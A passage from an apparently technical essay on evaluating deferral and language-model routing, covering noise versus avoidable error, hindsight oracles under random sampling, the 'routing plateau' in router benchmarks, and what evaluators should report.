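The two averages are of the noise and the avoidable error over the accepted cases. At every input, the noise and the avoidable error add up to 1 − η_h(x). Ranking affects the error by determining which cases are in S, so it needs no separate term. Adding one would count some mistakes twice, which is harmless in an upper bound but misleading about where the mistakes come from.

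At 80% coverage in the example, the perfect ordering has zero error, so the gap equals the model's error on the cases it keeps.

| Order of the cases | Noise | Avoidable error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model's confidence | 7.1 points | 4.4 points | 11.5 points |
| By the true chance of being right | 6.2 points | 0 | 6.2 points |

A better ranking helps mainly by leaving out the part of group C where the model's answer is probably wrong. The mistake in the printed term doesn't affect the experiments described above, which measured the gap directly.

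### When the responses are random

Choosing among language models reverses the usual situation, in which the label is random and the classifier's prediction is fixed. A mathematics problem has one correct answer, so its label isn't random, but a model that samples its words at random may solve the problem on one run and fail on the next. If model k solves question i with probability p_ik, a router that picks one model before seeing any response can be right with probability at most max_k p_ik. The hindsight oracle instead collects a response from every model and counts the question as correct if any response is right.

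Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, measures the difference between these two references. If the models' responses are independent, the oracle's score on a question is

1 − Π_k (1 − p_ik)

If ten models each succeed 10% of the time, independently of one another, the oracle scores 65%, while the best single choice is right 10% of the time. The oracle's score also depends on how much the models' successes overlap. It would be 10% if all ten succeeded on the same runs, and 100% if no two ever succeeded together.

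Chen used 30 stored responses per question from each of 11 open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice graduate-level science).

| Benchmark | Best fixed model | Best model for each question | Hindsight oracle | Oracle's excess over the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
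| GSM8K | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 0.37 points |
| MATH-500 | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% | 3.54 points |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% | 5.10 points |

The excess is what the oracle gains by seeing the responses first. Without assuming independence, the measured success rates are consistent with any excess from zero up to 0.47, 4.79 and 7.74 points respectively. The excess also depends on which models are in the pool and which program marks the answers. The GPQA-Diamond figure ranged from 5.10 to 6.63 points depending on the marking program.

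The excess came from a minority of questions, 13 of 500 on GSM8K and 73 of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. It averaged about 14 points on those questions in both benchmarks. The overall figure is larger for GPQA-Diamond because a larger share of its questions was affected. Chen's models sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which makes responses vary little, so more random sampling could produce a larger excess.

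Even the best model for each question is a demanding reference, because finding it requires knowing every model's success rate in advance. It can also include lucky guesses. If 11 models each picked a random option on a four-option question and repeated it on every run, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was right. That model would have a success rate of 100% on the question, but nothing in the question would indicate which model it was. Much of the 32-point difference between the best fixed model and the best model for each GPQA-Diamond question may come from such luck.

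Choosing and scoring on the same responses adds a further bias, since the model with the highest measured rate was often lucky in the sample. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measures this bias in a related choice, the number of responses a small model should vote over for each GPQA-Diamond question. An oracle that chose the best number per question appeared to gain 14 points for one model and 17 for another. Choosing on half of the responses and scoring on the other half lowered the oracle's score by 2.2 and 2.6 points.

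How much of the gap to the oracle a method closes also depends on the baseline. Bahuguna tested a rule that skips the full vote when the first few responses mostly agree. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy was 34.2% with one response, 36.8% with the rule, 36.9% with a vote on every question, and 48.6% for the oracle. The rule closes 18% of the gap between a single response and the oracle, but none of the gap between voting on every question and the oracle.

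Chen gives a similar example for routing. On 100 held-out MATH-500 questions, a simple router was right 79.7% of the time, the best choice for each question 85.0% and the oracle 88.3%. Even making the best choice for every question would leave 3.3 of the 8.6 points between the router and the oracle (38%). A fixed model did slightly better than the router, at 80.0%, so the same 3.3 points made up 40% of its gap to the oracle. The percentage rises as the system improves, so it means little unless the evaluator names the system.

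### The routing plateau

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five methods differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. One of these five looks up similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. Yet the best configuration on each benchmark fell 10.6 to 29.4 points short of a hindsight oracle.

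Lu and colleagues think this happens because routers mostly learn which models are good overall and fail to predict which model will answer a particular question correctly. Leading routers could choose different models on up to 70% of questions and still have similar accuracy, because they were right about equally often on those questions. Increasing the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 questions, using a larger text encoder and training it for the task raised accuracy by 1.24 points on average. The routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle.

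The oracle used one response per model, so some of the gap could be chance. To check this, the researchers sampled ten responses and labelled each model by the majority result. The oracle's accuracy on their own nine-model benchmark fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%, so about 93% of the gap remained. The majority oracle is still not the best single choice, because it treats a model that is right 60% of the time as always right, and one that is right 40% of the time as always wrong. But Chen's excesses of 0.4 to 5.1 points also suggest that variation between runs explains less than half of the gap, though they were measured on other models and questions.

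Repeated sampling cannot remove guesses that a model makes every time. If none of nine models can solve a four-option question and they guess independently, at least one will be right 92% of the time, but a router that must choose one answer will be right only 25% of the time. If a tenth of all questions were like this, they would add 6.7 points to the gap between the upper bound and the router. The largest gap occurred on EmbedLLM, which has 112 models, compared with 9 to 13 in the other benchmarks. Either lucky guesses or a pool with many specialised models would produce that pattern.

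Other evidence suggests that guessing explains only part of the gap. On the nine-model benchmark, the best router trailed the oracle by 10.5 points on knowledge and commonsense questions, which are mostly multiple-choice, and by 15.6 points on reading comprehension and question answering, where guessing is usually harder. But many answers in the reading and question-answering category earn partial credit for words they share with a reference answer, so the oracle can also gain by picking whichever wording happens to match best.

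The plateau is therefore good evidence that current routers are about equally effective, but weaker evidence that a better router could gain 10 to 30 points. An evaluator could get a tighter upper bound by asking each question in several wordings, with the options in different orders. Choosing the best model on some versions and scoring it on the others would remove much of the luck. Lu and colleagues suggest giving routers part of each model's response, which would add information that the question lacks.

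### Why abstention cannot validate an ignorance score

Researchers often support a new epistemic score by showing that accuracy rises when the model abstains on the highest-scoring cases. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, point out that this test cannot separate ignorance from noise, since dropping ambiguous cases also raises accuracy on the rest. Some evaluations of deferral have the same weakness because they assume an expert labels every deferred case correctly.

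The example shows both problems. Suppose we select 200 cases with each of three scores. The first score is random, the second ranks cases by noise and so picks group B, and the third ranks them by ignorance and so picks group C.

| Cases selected | Accuracy on the rest after abstention | System accuracy with an assumed perfect expert | System accuracy with the actual second decider |
|---|---|---|---|
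| 200 at random | 82.8% | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Group B | 88.5% | 90.8% | 82.8% |
| Group C | 88.5% | 90.8% | 88.8% |

Only the last column distinguishes the noise score from the ignorance score, and there selecting by noise is worse than selecting at random. Assuming a perfect expert also gives an accuracy of 90.8%, above the 89.8% limit.

Keller and colleagues use the actual gain to evaluate models that control robots from camera images and natural-language instructions. They hand a fixed number of starting situations to a stronger model and measure the change in success, which may be negative. If chance affects both models alike, a handover adds nothing on average, so a score that selects merely unpredictable situations produces little gain from them.

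This test has a weakness too, because individual outcomes are noisy. Keller and colleagues found that random variation in how the robot carried out a task obscured differences between situations within that task. Their standard test therefore mainly measured whether a score could distinguish well-covered tasks from poorly covered ones. A low result also doesn't prove that the score is wrong, since a second decider who shares the model's ignorance produces no gain. Repeated labels can show whether the score is wrong, because they let the evaluator compare it with the model's regret.

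### What to report

An evaluation of deferral should begin with the noise estimate and how the evaluator obtained it, including the number of votes per case and whether the annotators saw what the model sees. It should then state the share of the avoidable error that the system recovered, which is

(System accuracy − model accuracy) / avoidable error

The table applies this to two ways of deferring 200 cases in the example, with each review counting as 0.15 of a mistake.

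| Quantity | 200 random cases from B and C | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes error | 10.2% | 10.2% |
| Avoidable error | 7.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Gain in accuracy | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |
| Share recovered | 43% | 86% |
| Cost of reviews | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Net gain | 0 | 3.0 points |

The share recovered needs a range because its numerator and denominator are both estimates. With the earlier five-vote noise estimate, which was too low, the shares fall to 33% and 66%. The gain also varies from one test set to the next. When the system defers 200 random cases from B and C, the second decider changes the answer in about 40 of them, which gives the 3.0-point gain a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 4.2 points. Even if the Bayes error were known exactly, the share recovered could range from 25% to 60%. Mistakes in recording can also distort the gain.

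The share can exceed 100%. When the system defers both B and C, the clinician who examines the patients in the reworked group B adds 12 points, which is 171% of the error that was avoidable from the model's inputs. Such a result suggests that the reviewer has information the model lacks, but an evaluator should first check whether the noise estimate is too high or the labels share a source with the reviewer.

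For language models, the report should also state how many responses each model gave, how the evaluator marked them, and whether the system chose a model before or after seeing any responses. Chen recommends reporting the best single choice and the oracle's excess separately, in percentage points, before dividing either by a gap. With one response per model, the measured excess is always zero, so the evaluator needs repeated responses to estimate it.

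A report should give the resources an upper bound requires alongside its accuracy, because the bound may require more than the system being judged. Chen's oracle needs 11 responses per question and someone who can recognise a correct one, whereas a router uses only one response.
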